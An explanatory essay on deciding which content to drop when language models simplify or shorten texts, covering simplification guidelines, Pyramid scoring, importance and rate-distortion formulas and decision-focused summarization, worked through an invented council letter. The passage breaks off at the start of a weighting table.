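# Deciding what to leave out when AI simplifies or shortens a text

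## Rewriting tasks that have to drop content

Text simplification means rewriting a text so that more people can read and understand it. An editor who simplifies a text usually replaces rare words with common ones and splits long sentences, and may also reorder the material, explain it, or leave parts of it out. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do the same on request. Length reduction is a separate task that aims for fewer words, and the result may be harder to read than the original. For example, the abstract of a medical paper is far shorter than the paper but no easier to read. People often ask for simplification and length reduction at once.

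Plain language is simplified writing for a general audience. ISO's international standard *Plain language* (2023) defines it as writing in which the intended readers can easily find what they need, understand it and use it. Easy Read simplifies the text further for people who have difficulty reading, often people with intellectual disabilities. A typical page has large type, one short idea per sentence and a picture beside the text.

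### Why content goes missing

Any of these jobs can turn into lossy rewriting, meaning that a reader can't recover some of the source's content from the new text. The most obvious cause is a length limit. *Easy to read*, a short guide from the Publications Office of the EU for people who produce easy-to-read texts, limits booklets and leaflets to 20 pages. Those pages hold less text than the pages of an ordinary document, because large type, pictures and a new line for every sentence take up space. Another guidance page for producers, *easy read*, advises cutting a report down to an executive summary when converting it, so that the result isn't unmanageably long.

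A limit on reading effort can also force writers to drop content, even without a page limit. Inclusion Europe's *Information for all* (2017), a set of European standards for easy-to-read writing, tells writers to give people all the information they need, but no more than they need to understand the point. Writers can sometimes split a text instead of cutting it (Inclusion Europe prefers three smaller booklets to one 100-page book), but splitting is not always enough. According to *Text Adaptation to Plain Language and Easy Read via Automatic Post-Editing Cycles* (2025), Easy Read often requires writers to omit implicit information and reformulate abstract terms, which involves much more than finding easier synonyms.

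Simplifying a text can also remove content without making it shorter, when an everyday word doesn't preserve a technical distinction. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Quebec law. In everyday speech, "automobile" and "vehicle" mean nearly the same thing. In the statute, an automobile moves by mechanical force, while a vehicle may move by mechanical or human force, so a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile. An editor who replaces one word with the other because it sounds friendlier may change what an insurance policy covers.

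Very small changes can alter what a legal text means. Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, made 373 minimal edits to sentences from Quebec statutes, such as replacing "must" with "may", which turns a duty into a permission. The edited sentences kept about 93% of their words. Baral argues that losing a qualifier is more serious in an insurance clause, where it may leave the reader uninsured, than in a news summary, where it leaves the reader mildly misinformed.

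### A council letter

In this invented example, a council writes to a tenant whose housing payment it has just reduced. The letter's deadlines and the regulation it cites are also invented. The letter has eight content units, each a piece of information small enough to keep or drop on its own.

| Unit | Content | Wording in the letter | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The new, lower payment | From 1 June your housing payment is £84 a week. | 10 |
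| B | The reason | The reason is that your income has risen. | 8 |
| C | The right to ask for a review within one month | You have the right to ask for a review within one month. | 12 |
| D | The old rate continues meanwhile if the tenant asks within 14 days | If you ask within 14 days, the old rate continues until the review ends. | 14 |
| E | The regulation applied | We made this decision under regulation 12(3) of the Housing Payments (Changes in Income) Regulations 2024. | 16 |
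| F | The duty to report changes in income | You must tell us if your household's income changes again. | 10 |
| G | Overpayments will be recovered | If we pay you too much, we will recover it. | 10 |
| H | Telephone number and hours | Phone 01632 960142, weekdays from 9 to 5. | 8 |

The letter's units total 88 words. A housing officer now asks a language model for a version of at most 44 words. That maximum is the length budget, and the officer is the requester, meaning the person or organisation that asks for a rewrite, whether or not they will read it. Tighter phrasing could save a few words ("You can ask" means nearly the same as "You have the right to ask"), but the example treats the length of each unit as fixed, so at least half of the letter has to be cut.

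Every part of the letter has a use. The citation in E looks like the obvious cut, but an adviser helping the tenant may need it to know which rule the council applied. The telephone number matters a great deal to a tenant who could not follow the rest of the letter, though little to one who has no questions.

### Deletion and oversimplification

When a model shortens the letter, it may leave out unit C entirely, which is deletion, and the tenant never learns that a review is possible. It may also keep the unit but make it too vague to convey what it originally said, which is oversimplification. For example, "You can ask us to look at this again" mentions the review but not the month.

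The terms "deletion" and "oversimplification" come from *INFOLOSSQA* (Trienes, Joseph and colleagues, 2024), which found both in one sentence of a simplified medical abstract. The original reported that "acute/chronic" arm exercise, combined with electrical stimulation of the legs, improved the function of an artery in the arm. GPT-4 wrote that the exercise improved "arm function". Readers are no longer told that the finding covered both single sessions and repeated training (a deletion), and they will probably think the arm got stronger (an oversimplification).

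When a point is oversimplified, readers at least know it exists. A tenant who reads "You can ask us to look at this again" may well wonder how long they have to ask, and can phone to find out. If the whole of unit C has been cut, nothing on the page prompts the question.

The measured frequency of each kind of loss depends on how researchers define it. About three quarters of the losses that annotators marked in GPT-4's medical rewrites were oversimplifications. Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2025), in *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification*, found the opposite order in 2,659 annotations of simplified sentences from scientific abstracts. Important content was missing in about 20% of cases, and a concept had become too general in about 12%. But they counted a general term as an error only where it made the sentence contradict its source, which is a much stricter test than vagueness.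 Both studies used rewrites from 2023 and 2024 systems, so the rates are a poor guide to current models.

Some oversimplification is deliberate. Inclusion Europe's standards advise against percentages and big numbers such as 1,758,625 because they are hard to understand, and recommend words like "few" and "many" instead. The Publications Office of the EU has the same rule. *CardiffNLP at CLEARS-2025* (2025) used language models to produce Easy Read texts in Spanish, with a prompt that required the opposite. The model had to leave dates as they stood and could not change "2000 people" into "many people". The prompt treats numbers as something a truthful simplification has to keep. Both rules are for much the same readers, but it is hard to see how a model could follow both.

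### When simplification adds text

Simplified texts also gain content. In *Elaborative Simplification*, Srikanth and Li (2020) compared news articles with the versions that professional editors prepared for the youngest school readers. In 1,042 simplified articles, they confirmed 1,299 sentences whose content was absent from the original, a figure they consider a lower bound. Where one article mentioned the arteries of Egyptian mummies, the editors added "An artery is a tube that moves blood through the body." They then explained that the artery could show whether the person had been healthy, which the original left readers to infer.

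Explanations like these often make a text usable, but they add words. "A review means that a different officer checks the decision" would be a sensible addition to the council letter. It is as long as unit A, so under a fixed word limit it can only go in if something the council wrote comes out. Someone who asks for a text that is both shorter and better explained is therefore asking for more of the original to be cut than the word count suggests.

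### Why "keep the meaning" is not an instruction

Prompts for shortening a text tend to give a target length and tell the model to keep everything important. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026) told a model to cut a sentence to between 60% and 80% of its words "while preserving all essential meaning". The summarising prompt in *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* (2026) sets a target in characters, with a tolerance of 15%, and requires the model to keep all key facts, names, numbers and events. Neither prompt gives criteria for deciding which meaning is essential or which facts are key.

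The instruction to "keep the meaning" does no harm in a light trim, because many sentences contain words that a model can cut without changing the content. But all eight units of the council letter carry meaning, and they don't fit in 44 words. A model that keeps to the word limit has to lose some of that meaning, and the instruction gives it no way to tell a small loss from a serious one. The officer will get 44 words that probably read well, with no sign that the model chose what to leave out.

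Researchers who evaluate simplification have run into the same difficulty. *Profiling German Text Simplification with Interpretable Model-Fingerprints* (2026) describes the task as changing the form of a text while "perfectly preserving its semantic content", and acknowledges that the two aims are in tension. In *DETECT*, Korobeynikova, Battisti and colleagues (2025) began with a more realistic standard. Their first draft of instructions for LLM judges (language models that assess a text) defined meaning preservation as "omitting only the least important details". This definition is reasonable, but it can't be applied until someone has ranked the details by importance.

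In one of their own test cases, GPT-4o and a human reviewer disagreed about which missing details mattered. In the original sentence, Donald Trump remarked at the White House on a Sunday evening that if containment measures could hold deaths to 100,000, everyone would have done a good job. The simplified version kept the remark about deaths and a good job but left out the time, the place and the containment measures. GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave it 80 out of 100 for meaning and noted the missing time and place. The human reviewer gave it 60 because, without the containment measures, a reader cannot tell that people were dying of COVID-19.

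Under the error scheme in *Dancing Between Success and Failure* (2023), annotators record a deletion as a successful "generalization" if the deleted words were irrelevant and as a "bad deletion" if they were relevant. In a sentence about volatile organic chemicals increasing in abundance in the lower atmosphere, for example, cutting "in abundance" counts as an improvement and cutting "volatile organic" as an error. The paper acknowledges that relevance is inherently subjective and varies with the user, the domain and the annotator.

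Raters can still disagree when the definition is tighter. Beauchemin and colleagues replaced "meaning" with "legal meaning", which a simplification preserves if it conveys the legal details and exceptions and does not misrepresent the law. Five law students used this definition to rate 297 simplified passages from insurance forms on a ten-point scale, and their scores matched only about 26% of the time. Most of them were also reluctant to call any two sentences equivalent, so the top rating means only that legal meaning "tends to be preserved".

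Vendeville and colleagues describe simplification as removing unimportant information and adding important information, where importance depends on the goal. A language learner can do without some of the technical detail in a scientific abstract, but the same detail may be crucial for a non-expert who wants to understand the science. This description is more useful than "keep the meaning" because a requester can see from it what to specify. It doesn't settle what counts as essential for a given reader and purpose, or who decides. The tenant, the housing officer and the council's lawyer could each list the units that must stay in the letter, and there is no reason to expect everything on their lists to fit into 44 words.

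## How people rank the content of a text, and how far they agree

To learn which content matters in a text, researchers usually ask several people to shorten it, then compare what each person kept. People tend to agree on a small core and differ about much of the rest.

### Early evidence on agreement

*The formation of abstracts by the selection of sentences* (Rath, Resnick and Savage, 1961) compared the sentences people picked to represent an article with those picked by computer programs that looked for frequent words. The programs chose nearly the same sentences as one another. People's choices varied considerably more, though less than random picks would have, and overlapped very little with the programs' choices.

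*Evaluating Content Selection in Human- or Machine-Generated Summaries* (Passonneau and Nenkova, 2003) reports on six people who each chose 20 sentences from each of ten *Scientific American* articles. On average, all six agreed on only 1.6 of the 20, or 8%. This measure is strict, because one dissenter rules a sentence out, and two sentences that make the same point in different words don't match. The agreement is still far above chance. If six people each picked 20 sentences at random from an article of 100, all six would pick the same sentence in fewer than one article in a hundred.

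When the same people repeated the task, they matched their own earlier choices only 55% of the time. Resnick (1961), in *Part II. The reliability of people in selecting sentences*, suggested that an article may have many equally representative sets of sentences. That is plausible for a magazine article, which often repeats its main points, but less reassuring for the council letter, where only units C and D mention a review.

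People still disagree about what to include when researchers compare pieces of information instead of whole sentences. Passonneau and Nenkova describe an experiment in which van Halteren and Teufel collected 50 summaries of one 600-word text, each 100 words long. A single summary contained between 32 and 55 distinct pieces of information, and the total across summaries kept growing as they added more. Van Halteren and Teufel found no consensus on the ideal content. The summaries also didn't fall into a few distinct groups, so two or three competing views of what mattered can't explain the variation.

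Agreement also depends on how short the new text has to be. Jing and colleagues, also cited by Passonneau and Nenkova, found that people agreed well when writing very short summaries and less well when writing longer ones. People apparently agree on the most important point but rank the less important ones differently. The council letter has to lose half its words, a mild cut by the standards of summarising. Nearly everyone will keep the new payment, but people will disagree about the units of middling importance.

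Guidelines and training don't remove disagreement about which sentences matter. For *Artemis* (2020), a method for marking the important sentences in a document, five judges read each document and chose up to three sentences for a short summary. At least three of the five agreed on an average of 1.3 sentences per document. Their overall agreement was 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On ten documents, the developers who had helped design the guidelines agreed only moderately with a group of judges trained to apply them.

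Part of the disagreement may come from forcing people to choose between sentences. In *Centroid-based summarization of multiple documents*, judges instead rated how useful each sentence would be in a summary, and their agreement was "quite high", although it dipped for summaries 20% to 30% as long as the source. If two judges consider two sentences about equally useful, their ratings will show that they agree, but if each has to pick one sentence, they may pick different ones and appear to disagree.

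### The Pyramid method

Passonneau and Nenkova made use of this variation. Their Pyramid method scores the content of a summary by counting how many people chose each piece of information, without relying on a single ideal summary. *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) gives a fuller account.

Several people each write a summary of the same source. An annotator then compares the summaries and groups phrases that convey the same information, even if the wording differs. Each group becomes one content unit, no longer than a clause, and its weight is the number of summaries that contain it. In one example, six people summarised articles about an industrial espionage case involving the carmakers General Motors and Volkswagen. All six mentioned that an executive named Lopez had left GM for VW, so that unit has a weight of 6. Three gave the date, March 1993, so that unit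 has a weight of 3. When the annotator sorts the units by weight, they form a pyramid, with a few at the top that everyone included and many at the bottom that only one person included.

To score a new summary, an annotator finds the units it contains and adds up their weights. Anything that none of the original writers included counts as zero. The score is this total divided by the best total possible with the same number of units:

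score = (sum of the weights of the X units in the new summary) ÷ (sum of the X largest weights in the pyramid)

The highest score is 1, and different summaries can reach it. If two units share the top weight and four share the next, a four-unit summary scores 1 if it includes both of the top units and any two of the other four, which allows six combinations.

Matching a summary to the units also takes judgment. In a 2005 trial, pairs of untrained annotators matched the same summaries to the same pyramids, and their agreement, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.49 to 0.68. The resulting scores were closer than this suggests, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.92, so changing the annotator would usually have made little difference to which summaries scored higher.

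### Scoring the council letter

Suppose that four members of the council's staff each cut the letter to 44 words or fewer by keeping four units.

| Writer | Units kept | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, F | 40 |
| 2 | A, B, C, G | 40 |
| 3 | A, B, F, H | 36 |
| 4 | A, C, D, H | 44 |

The new payment (A) gets a weight of 4. The reason (B) and the right to a review (C) get 3 each. The duty to report changes (F) and the telephone number (H) get 2 each, and the 14-day rule (D) and the warning about overpayments (G) get 1 each. Nobody kept the regulation (E), so its weight is 0. The highest possible total for a version with four units is 12, from A, B, C and either F or H.

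A language model produces a version that keeps A, B, F and H, as the third writer did. The weights add up to 4 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 11, so it scores 11/12, or about 0.92, but it doesn't tell the tenant that a review is possible. A version that keeps A, C, D and H, as the fourth writer did, has a total weight of 4 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 10 and scores 10/12, or about 0.83. It leaves out the reason for the change but tells the tenant about the review and how to keep the old rate in the meantime. Most tenants would probably be better off with the second version, even though it scores lower.

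In this scoring, omitting a unit lowers the score by the unit's weight minus the weight of whatever replaced it. Replacing C with F lowers the score by one point because three writers kept C and two kept F. The score doesn't account for the money a tenant might lose by never asking for a review.

The importance weight that matters for the tenant measures how much a given reader with a given purpose loses if a content unit is left out. Pyramid weights measure salience, or how prominently people treat a unit, by how many writers keep it when they shorten the text. Salience and importance often coincide, since people try to keep what matters. They are likely to diverge when a unit is useless to most readers but vital to a few, or when the writers will never be in the reader's position.

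Passonneau and Nenkova call frequency an indirect source of evidence about perceived importance. Nenkova and colleagues note that the arithmetic also works with other weights. The council could raise the weights for C and D without changing the rest of the procedure, but it would need another way to choose them.

The basic score also doesn't penalise a summary for containing too little. A version of the letter containing only unit A scores 4/4, because no other single unit has a higher weight. Nenkova and colleagues therefore offer a modified score, which divides the summary's total weight by the highest total possible with the average number of units in the human summaries. The council's writers kept four units each, so the one-unit version now scores 4/12. In the 2005 trial, the modified score distinguished better between systems and agreed more closely with other human ratings.

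### How many writers a stable score needs

To find out how many summaries a pyramid needs, Nenkova and colleagues used ten summaries for each of three sets of articles. When they built a pyramid from one person's summary, the score of a new summary could vary by as much as 0.5 depending on whose summary they had used. They then checked whether scores from smaller pyramids led to the same conclusion about pairs of summaries as scores from a pyramid built from nine.

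| Summaries in the pyramid | Verdict differs from that of nine | Better summary placed below the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 8% |
| 2 | 26% | 3% |
| 3 | 18% | 1% |
| 4 | 14% | 0% |
| 5 | 10% | 0% |

The last column gives the rate among pairs that clearly differed under the nine-summary pyramid. With five summaries, most of the remaining errors were missed differences. Nenkova and colleagues concluded that a stable score takes about five summaries, and that four or five is a good compromise between stability and annotation work.

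A score is stable if another handful of similar writers would produce much the same result. Advanced undergraduates and graduate students with strong verbal skills wrote the additional summaries for this test, and the weighting assumes that all the writers are equally good at the task. Five housing officers could give the council letter very stable weights and still all undervalue the 14-day rule if none of them has had to pay rent out of a reduced payment while waiting for a review. More housing officers would not correct that, though a tenant or a welfare adviser on the panel might.

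### What professional editors cut

People who simplify texts for a living rank content as part of the job. The best-known record of their choices comes from Newsela, a company that supplies schools with news articles its editors have rewritten for several reading levels. *Problems in Current Text Simplification Research* (Xu, Callison-Burch and Napoles, 2015) introduced the collection to researchers as an improvement on Simple Wikipedia, which most simplification research had relied on until then.

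Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Discourse Level Factors for Sentence Deletion in Text Simplification*, had people match the sentences of 50 Newsela articles to the sentences of their simplified versions. They found no counterpart for 17.2% of the original sentences in the versions for middle school (grades 6 to 8) and 44.8% in the versions for elementary school (grades 3 to 5). These percentages understate how much the editors removed, because a sentence counted as kept even if only part of its content survived. The rates varied widely between articles.

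Zhong and colleagues used software to arrange the sentences of each article in a tree according to how they depend on one another, with the main statements at the top and supporting detail further down. Editors were more likely to cut sentences that were low in the tree. They tended to cut sentences that elaborate on another sentence, particularly for elementary readers. For middle-school readers, they were less likely to cut a sentence that explains another one. Topic made a small difference in the middle-school versions, where articles about law and money lost a few percentage points more of their sentences than other articles did, and science articles lost fewer.

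An editor who applied these habits to the council letter might cut unit D, the 14-day rule. The rule elaborates on the right to a review, so it sits below C in the letter's structure, even though it carries the earlier deadline. The editor would probably keep the reason for the change, because it is an explanation. News editors can usually cut detail because a child who misses it loses very little, but the reader of an official letter may have to act on it.

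Deletions in Newsela are also ambiguous evidence about importance, because editors may drop a sentence that matters little or one that is too hard for a nine-year-old and would take too long to explain. Deleted sentences were more likely than kept ones to contain connecting words such as "because" or "but", which Zhong and colleagues read as a possible sign that editors were removing complex sentences.

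Zhong and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which sentences the editors would delete. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of actual deletions a classifier finds with the share of its predicted deletions that are right. The best classifier scored 65.2 out of 100 for elementary school, where random guessing scored 45.2, and 59.7 for middle school, where random guessing scored 29.5. These were small networks, and current models may well do better. But Zhong and colleagues suspected that the task was hard partly because the editors may have had no specific strategy for choosing middle-school cuts by content alone.

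### What editors add

The explanations that Newsela's editors add are also evidence of their priorities. Srikanth and Li sorted the 1,299 added sentences they had confirmed by how closely each was tied to its article. About a third (406) were general statements that would fit many articles and could have come from a dictionary, such as "A deal between two countries is called a treaty." The largest group (470) made sense only in context, and writing them required an editor to work out what a child would fail to infer. For example, one article described a girl who attends two schools each year and gets lower grades at one of them, and the editors added that switching between schools makes it harder to learn.

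Srikanth and Li studied how editors explain things and set aside the question of when they choose to add an explanation. They argue that this choice often depends on what the writer believes about the readers' background and ability, and on the writer's own sense of how much explanation is enough. Two editors with the same article and word limit could therefore make different cuts because they imagine different readers.

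*Elaborative Simplification as Implicit Questions Under Discussion* (Wu, Sheffield and colleagues, 2023) makes some of this reasoning explicit by treating each added explanation as the answer to a question that the text raises but doesn't state. The researchers wrote out these questions for about 1,300 additions. Language models produced substantially better explanations when the researchers had them generate the question first.

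An editor could use the same idea to decide what to cut. A tenant who reads that the payment has fallen to £84 will probably want to know why, and then whether they can do anything about it. Unit B answers the first question, and C and D answer the second. Few tenants would ask which regulation the council applied, although a welfare adviser might ask that first. Unlike a count of 3 or 1, a list of questions gives a reason for each unit's rank, and someone who knows the readers can check whether the questions are the right ones.

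## Formulas for importance and for choosing under a length limit

To shorten the council letter by calculation, a program needs each unit's length and importance weight. Length is easy to count. The Pyramid method counts how many writers keep a unit, but this measures only salience, so researchers have looked for other definitions of importance. Some are based on what the reader already knows, others on the loss that shortening causes or the decision the reader has to make.

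### What the source stresses and what the reader knows

Peyrard (2018), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, treats a text as a collection of semantic units, much like the content units of the letter. Each unit has a share of the text, and the shares add up to 1. A unit's share can stand for how often the text mentions it or how much it contributes to the overall meaning. Each unit also has a share of the reader's existing knowledge, which is large if the reader knows the unit well.

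Peyrard then uses information theory, the mathematics of how surprising a message is, to define three properties of a summary. In the formulas, s is a unit's share of the summary, d is its share of the source, and k is its share of what the reader knows. N is the number of possible units, and each sum covers all N units.

- Redundancy = log N + Σ s log s. It is lowest when the summary spreads its content evenly over the units and repeats nothing.
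- Relevance = Σ s log d. It is high when the summary concentrates on what the source stresses.
- Informativeness = −Σ s log k. It is high when the summary concentrates on what the reader doesn't know.

Relevance and informativeness can conflict, because a source may spend most of its length on things the reader has heard before. Peyrard therefore looks for a single weight that combines d and k, and sets four requirements for it. If two units have equal shares of the source, the one the reader knows less well must get the higher weight. If the reader knows two units equally well, the one with the larger share of the source must get the higher weight. The information measured by the combined weight must be a weighted sum of the information in d and in k, and all the weights must add up to 1. Only one family of formulas meets all four:

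importance = (1/C) × d^α / k^β

The positive numbers α and β set how much relevance and informativeness count, and C is a constant that makes the weights add up to 1. The best summary is the one whose shares come closest to these weights. Choosing that summary is the same as maximising α times relevance plus β times informativeness, minus redundancy.

Suppose a longer version of the council letter gave a share of 0.5 to the payment, 0.3 to the duty to report changes and 0.2 to reviews. A long-standing tenant knows a lot about payments and little about reviews. The opposite is true of a new tenant who used to work in the council's review team. With α and β both set to 1, the weights are as follows.

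| Topic | Share of the source | Long-standing tenant knows | Importance | Former review officer knows | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.1 | 0.79 |
| Reporting changes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.3 | 0.16 |
| Reviews | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.6 | 0.05 |

The payment takes up half of the letter, yet it ranks last for the long-standing tenant. Reviews rank first for that tenant but last for the former officer, so one shortened letter can't suit both.

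Peyrard also uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread, to estimate how many equally good summaries a text allows. For three topics, it ranges from 0, when one topic has all the weight, to about 1.58 bits, when all three are equal. It is 0.91 for the former officer, whose summary should clearly be about the payment, and 1.47 for the long-standing tenant, for whom several different summaries would be nearly as good as each other. This fits Resnick's suggestion that an article may have many equally representative sets of sentences. People may disagree about how to summarize a text because its weights are nearly equal.

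Peyrard tested the formula on news summaries from two annual competitions, each with more than 50 computer systems. He compared the formula's scores with human Pyramid scores using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On ordinary summaries, the formula reached 0.294, compared with 0.225 for the best older method. On summaries for someone who had already read earlier articles on the same story, it reached 0.211, just above the best older method's 0.205. These correlations are weak, but the test was crude because Peyrard used single words as units and, for the ordinary summaries, assumed that the reader knew every word equally well. Even a stronger correlation would have shown only that the formula tracks salience.

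A more basic problem is that the formula has no term for consequences. The real council letter mentions each unit once, so if shares count mentions, all the units have the same d and their ranking depends only on what the tenant knows. Hardly any tenant has heard of regulation 12(3), so the citation would rank at or near the top. Many tenants know they have to report a change in income, so that unit would rank low, even though a tenant who forgets may have to pay money back.

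Peyrard suggests adjusting for a reader's interests by entering a low k for the units the reader cares about. An officer could use this to move the review far up the ranking. But k would then no longer describe what the tenant knows, and the formula would only reproduce a judgment the officer had already made.

### Loss as distortion

Rate-distortion theory is the branch of information theory about lossy compression, such as shrinking a photograph to a smaller file. The rate is the size of the compressed version, and the distortion measures how much the result differs from the original. The theory gives the lowest rate that any method could achieve for a given distortion.

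Arda and Yener (2025) adapted the theory to summaries in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*. A computer rebuilds a compressed photograph before anyone looks at it, but people read a summary directly, so its wording matters as well as its length. Arda and Yener define the rate as the summary's length divided by the text's length, and the distortion as any function that assigns a number of zero or more to each pair of text and summary.

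Their small example has four equally likely "texts", 0000, 0001, 0011 and 0111, and four possible summaries, 0, 1, 00 and 111. A table lists the distortion for each pairing. For example, summarising 0001 as 0 gives a distortion of 1, and summarising 0111 as 0 gives a distortion of 3. The best average distortion is 0.75 when a summary may be a quarter as long as the text, 0.25 when it may be half as long, and 0 when it may be three quarters as long. Arda and Yener prove that a curve calculated from the distortion table and the probabilities of the texts sets a limit that no summariser can beat, apart from a small allowance when summaries vary in length.

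The proof works for any table of distortions, so whoever chooses the table decides what counts as important. Summarising 0111 as "0" is three times as bad as summarising 0001 that way because Arda and Yener chose those numbers. For real news articles, they needed a measure that a computer could apply automatically. They used a language model to turn each text and summary into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and took the squared distance between the two lists. They describe the search for the best measure as an active research topic. This kind of distance depends on how much a change shifts the overall meaning, and changing "one month" to "one week" in the council letter may barely shift it.

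The choice of measure sometimes matters less. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) studied systems in which one language model compresses a document and another answers questions from the result. Answering models of different sizes ranked in the same order whether distortion was measured by wrong answers or by difference in meaning. This suggests that either measure can be used to compare models, but it doesn't help an officer decide which sentence of a letter to cut.

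Graves, Ning and Basu (2019), in *An information theoretic model for summarization, and some basic results*, include explicit "semantic weights" in their model, which state how important it is to convey each possible meaning. They note that rarity is a poor guide to importance. For example, smog may be less likely than a typhoon, but a weather summary needs the typhoon more. They leave the choice of weights open, and show that any summary is optimal under some set of weights, such as one that gives 1 to exactly what the summary conveys and 0 to everything else. A proof that a summary is optimal is therefore of little use without the weights and the reasons for them.

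### Counting unanswered questions

Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*, measure distortion in a way that is easier to check. They break a document into assertions and, for each assertion, write questions that it answers. The distortion of a summary is the number of questions it leaves unanswered, and the rate of an assertion is the number of words needed to state it. They arrange the assertions in levels, from the main points down to the details, and every question within a level counts the same.

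With equal weights, the ideal summary is easy to find. The shortest way to answer k questions is to keep the k assertions that take the fewest words. If we treat the council letter as one level with one question per unit, the shortest units are the reason (B) and the telephone number (H), at eight words each. Next come the new payment (A), the duty to report changes (F) and the warning about overpayments (G), at ten words each. Five units would take at least 46 words, so a version within the length budget can answer at most four questions. The ideal summary therefore keeps B, H and two of the ten-word units, for example A with either F or G. It takes 36 words and leaves out the right to a review (C), which takes 12.

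A version with A, B, C and H also answers four questions within the budget, but it is rated slightly less efficient because it takes 38 words. The measure also does not distinguish between A, F and G, so a version that never mentions the new payment could be just as "ideal" as one that does.

The result also depends on how someone divides the letter. Suppose that C becomes two assertions, "You have the right to ask for a review" (nine words) and "You have one month to ask" (six words). Both are among the shortest units, and the ideal version now keeps them along with B, H and one ten-word unit, for a total of 41 words. It dropped the review before, although the tenant's rights haven't changed.

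This method builds on *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* (Claypoole, Gong and colleagues, 2025), which splits overlapping questions into parts that share no information, to avoid counting anything twice. The researchers acknowledge that deciding what overlaps takes "some human-like judgement" and give that job to a language model.

Gong and colleagues allow different levels to have different weights, but describe these weights as implicit and dependent on the task. Their method is meant for comparing models and is useful for that. They had several models summarise long passages at increasing lengths, then had GPT-4.1-mini answer questions from the summaries. Below about 300 words, small models did about as well as larger ones. Beyond about 500 words, the small models made poor use of the extra space, and GPT-4.1-mini answered fewer questions from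 some longer summaries than from shorter ones. An officer could use the same test to see how much of the letter a model keeps, but would first have to decide which questions matter most.

### Keeping the reader's decision the same

The third approach starts from what the reader has to decide. Hsu and Tan (2021) observe in *Decision-Focused Summarization* that an ordinary summary of a patient's notes may include a knee injury even when the doctor is assessing the risk of pancreatic cancer. Searching the notes for "pancreas" wouldn't fully solve this, because it could miss the patient's smoking history, which also affects the risk.

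Their main requirement is that the summary should lead to the same decision as the full text:

f(summary) ≈ f(full text)

Here f is a model trained on past cases to make the decision from the text. Hsu and Tan add two requirements. The chosen sentences should reflect the range of decisions that the individual sentences of the full text would suggest, so that a summary of mixed reviews isn't uniformly positive. They also shouldn't repeat each other.

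Hsu and Tan tested the idea on Yelp restaurant reviews. They used a model that predicts a restaurant's average rating after 50 reviews from the text of its first ten. Their program, DecSum, picked sentences that produced almost the same prediction as all ten reviews, with an average squared difference of 0.0005. The difference for the best ordinary summariser was 0.339, hardly better than for sentences picked at random (0.356).

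DecSum's summaries helped people much less than they helped the model. Hsu and Tan showed people summaries of two restaurants whose first ten reviews had the same average rating, and asked which would be rated higher after 50 reviews. With DecSum's sentences, people were right 54.7% of the time, only slightly better than chance. With sentences from the other methods, they did no better than guessing. Given DecSum's sentences for the same restaurants, the model was right 85.5% of the time. A summary can evidently contain enough information for a model to make a decision without helping people much.

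*Decision-Focused Summarization* predates current language models, but researchers are still working on the idea. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) applies it to financial texts that language models have compressed. It argues that researchers mostly judge compression by task scores and summary quality, without checking whether the compressed text still implies the same decision as the source.

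For the council letter, the decision approach correctly treats the right to a review as important. A tenant who reads the full letter can decide whether to ask for a review, and whether to do it within 14 days to keep the old rate. A tenant who reads a version without C and D can't consider either choice. The approach also shows why the reason (B) matters more to some tenants than to others. Someone whose income hasn't risen learns from B that the council has made a mistake, which is a reason to ask for a review.

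Most tenants who received the full letter may never have asked for a review, perhaps because the letter was hard to read. If f is trained on their behaviour, it will predict that the next tenant won't ask either. A summary without C leads to the same prediction, so it counts as perfectly faithful. The council would then have to base f on what a tenant who understood the letter would do, rather than on what tenants usually do. Someone also has to choose which decision f should predict. A tenant may use the same letter months later to check whether a pay rise needs reporting, and for that purpose F is the unit that matters.

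### Choosing what fits

Once every unit has a weight and a length, choosing what to keep becomes a knapsack problem, named after the task of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. If w is a unit's importance weight, l its length in words, and x is 1 for a unit that stays and 0 for one that goes, the problem for the council letter is:

make Σ w × x as large as possible, subject to Σ l × x ≤ 44

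*A Study of Global Inference Algorithms in Multi-Document Summarization* (McDonald, 2007) used a version of this to summarise groups of news articles. A summary's score was the total relevance of its sentences minus a penalty for each overlapping pair. Without the penalties, this is the knapsack problem. McDonald calls the scoring functions "completely arbitrary" and leaves experts in the subject to define them.

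Choosing units in order of importance until the space runs out can miss the best combination. McDonald gives a small example with a length limit of 5 and three items: one of value 3 and length 4, one of value 2 and length 3, and one of value 2 and length 2. Taking the most valuable item first leaves no room for either of the others, for a total value of 3. The two less valuable items fit together and have a total value of 4. In McDonald's tests on news, the program that took the most important units first tended to pick long sentences early and then had no space for other relevant ones.

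A more reliable method takes the units one at a time and keeps a table of the best selection found so far for each possible length. For each new unit, it checks whether adding the unit to a shorter selection beats the best selection without it. With only eight units, a computer can try all 256 combinations instead.

Gillick and Favre (2009), in *A Scalable Global Model for Summarization*, gave the weights to smaller pieces of information, which they call concepts, and counted each concept only once even if the summary repeated it. In practice, their concepts were pairs of neighbouring words, weighted by the number of articles that contained them. This system scored 0.345 on the Pyramid measure, against 0.295 for their version of McDonald's system. Counting articles works when there are several on the same event, because journalists repeat the main facts. In a single letter where each fact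 appears only once, it would give every unit the same weight.

### The tenant's weights and the council's

A person therefore has to supply the weights for the letter. Suppose a tenant and a council manager each score the eight units from 1 to 10 by how much would be lost without them. The tenant cares most about the payment and how to change it. The manager wants tenants to report changes in income and not to be surprised when the council recovers an overpayment.

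| Unit | Content | Words | Tenant's weight | Council's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
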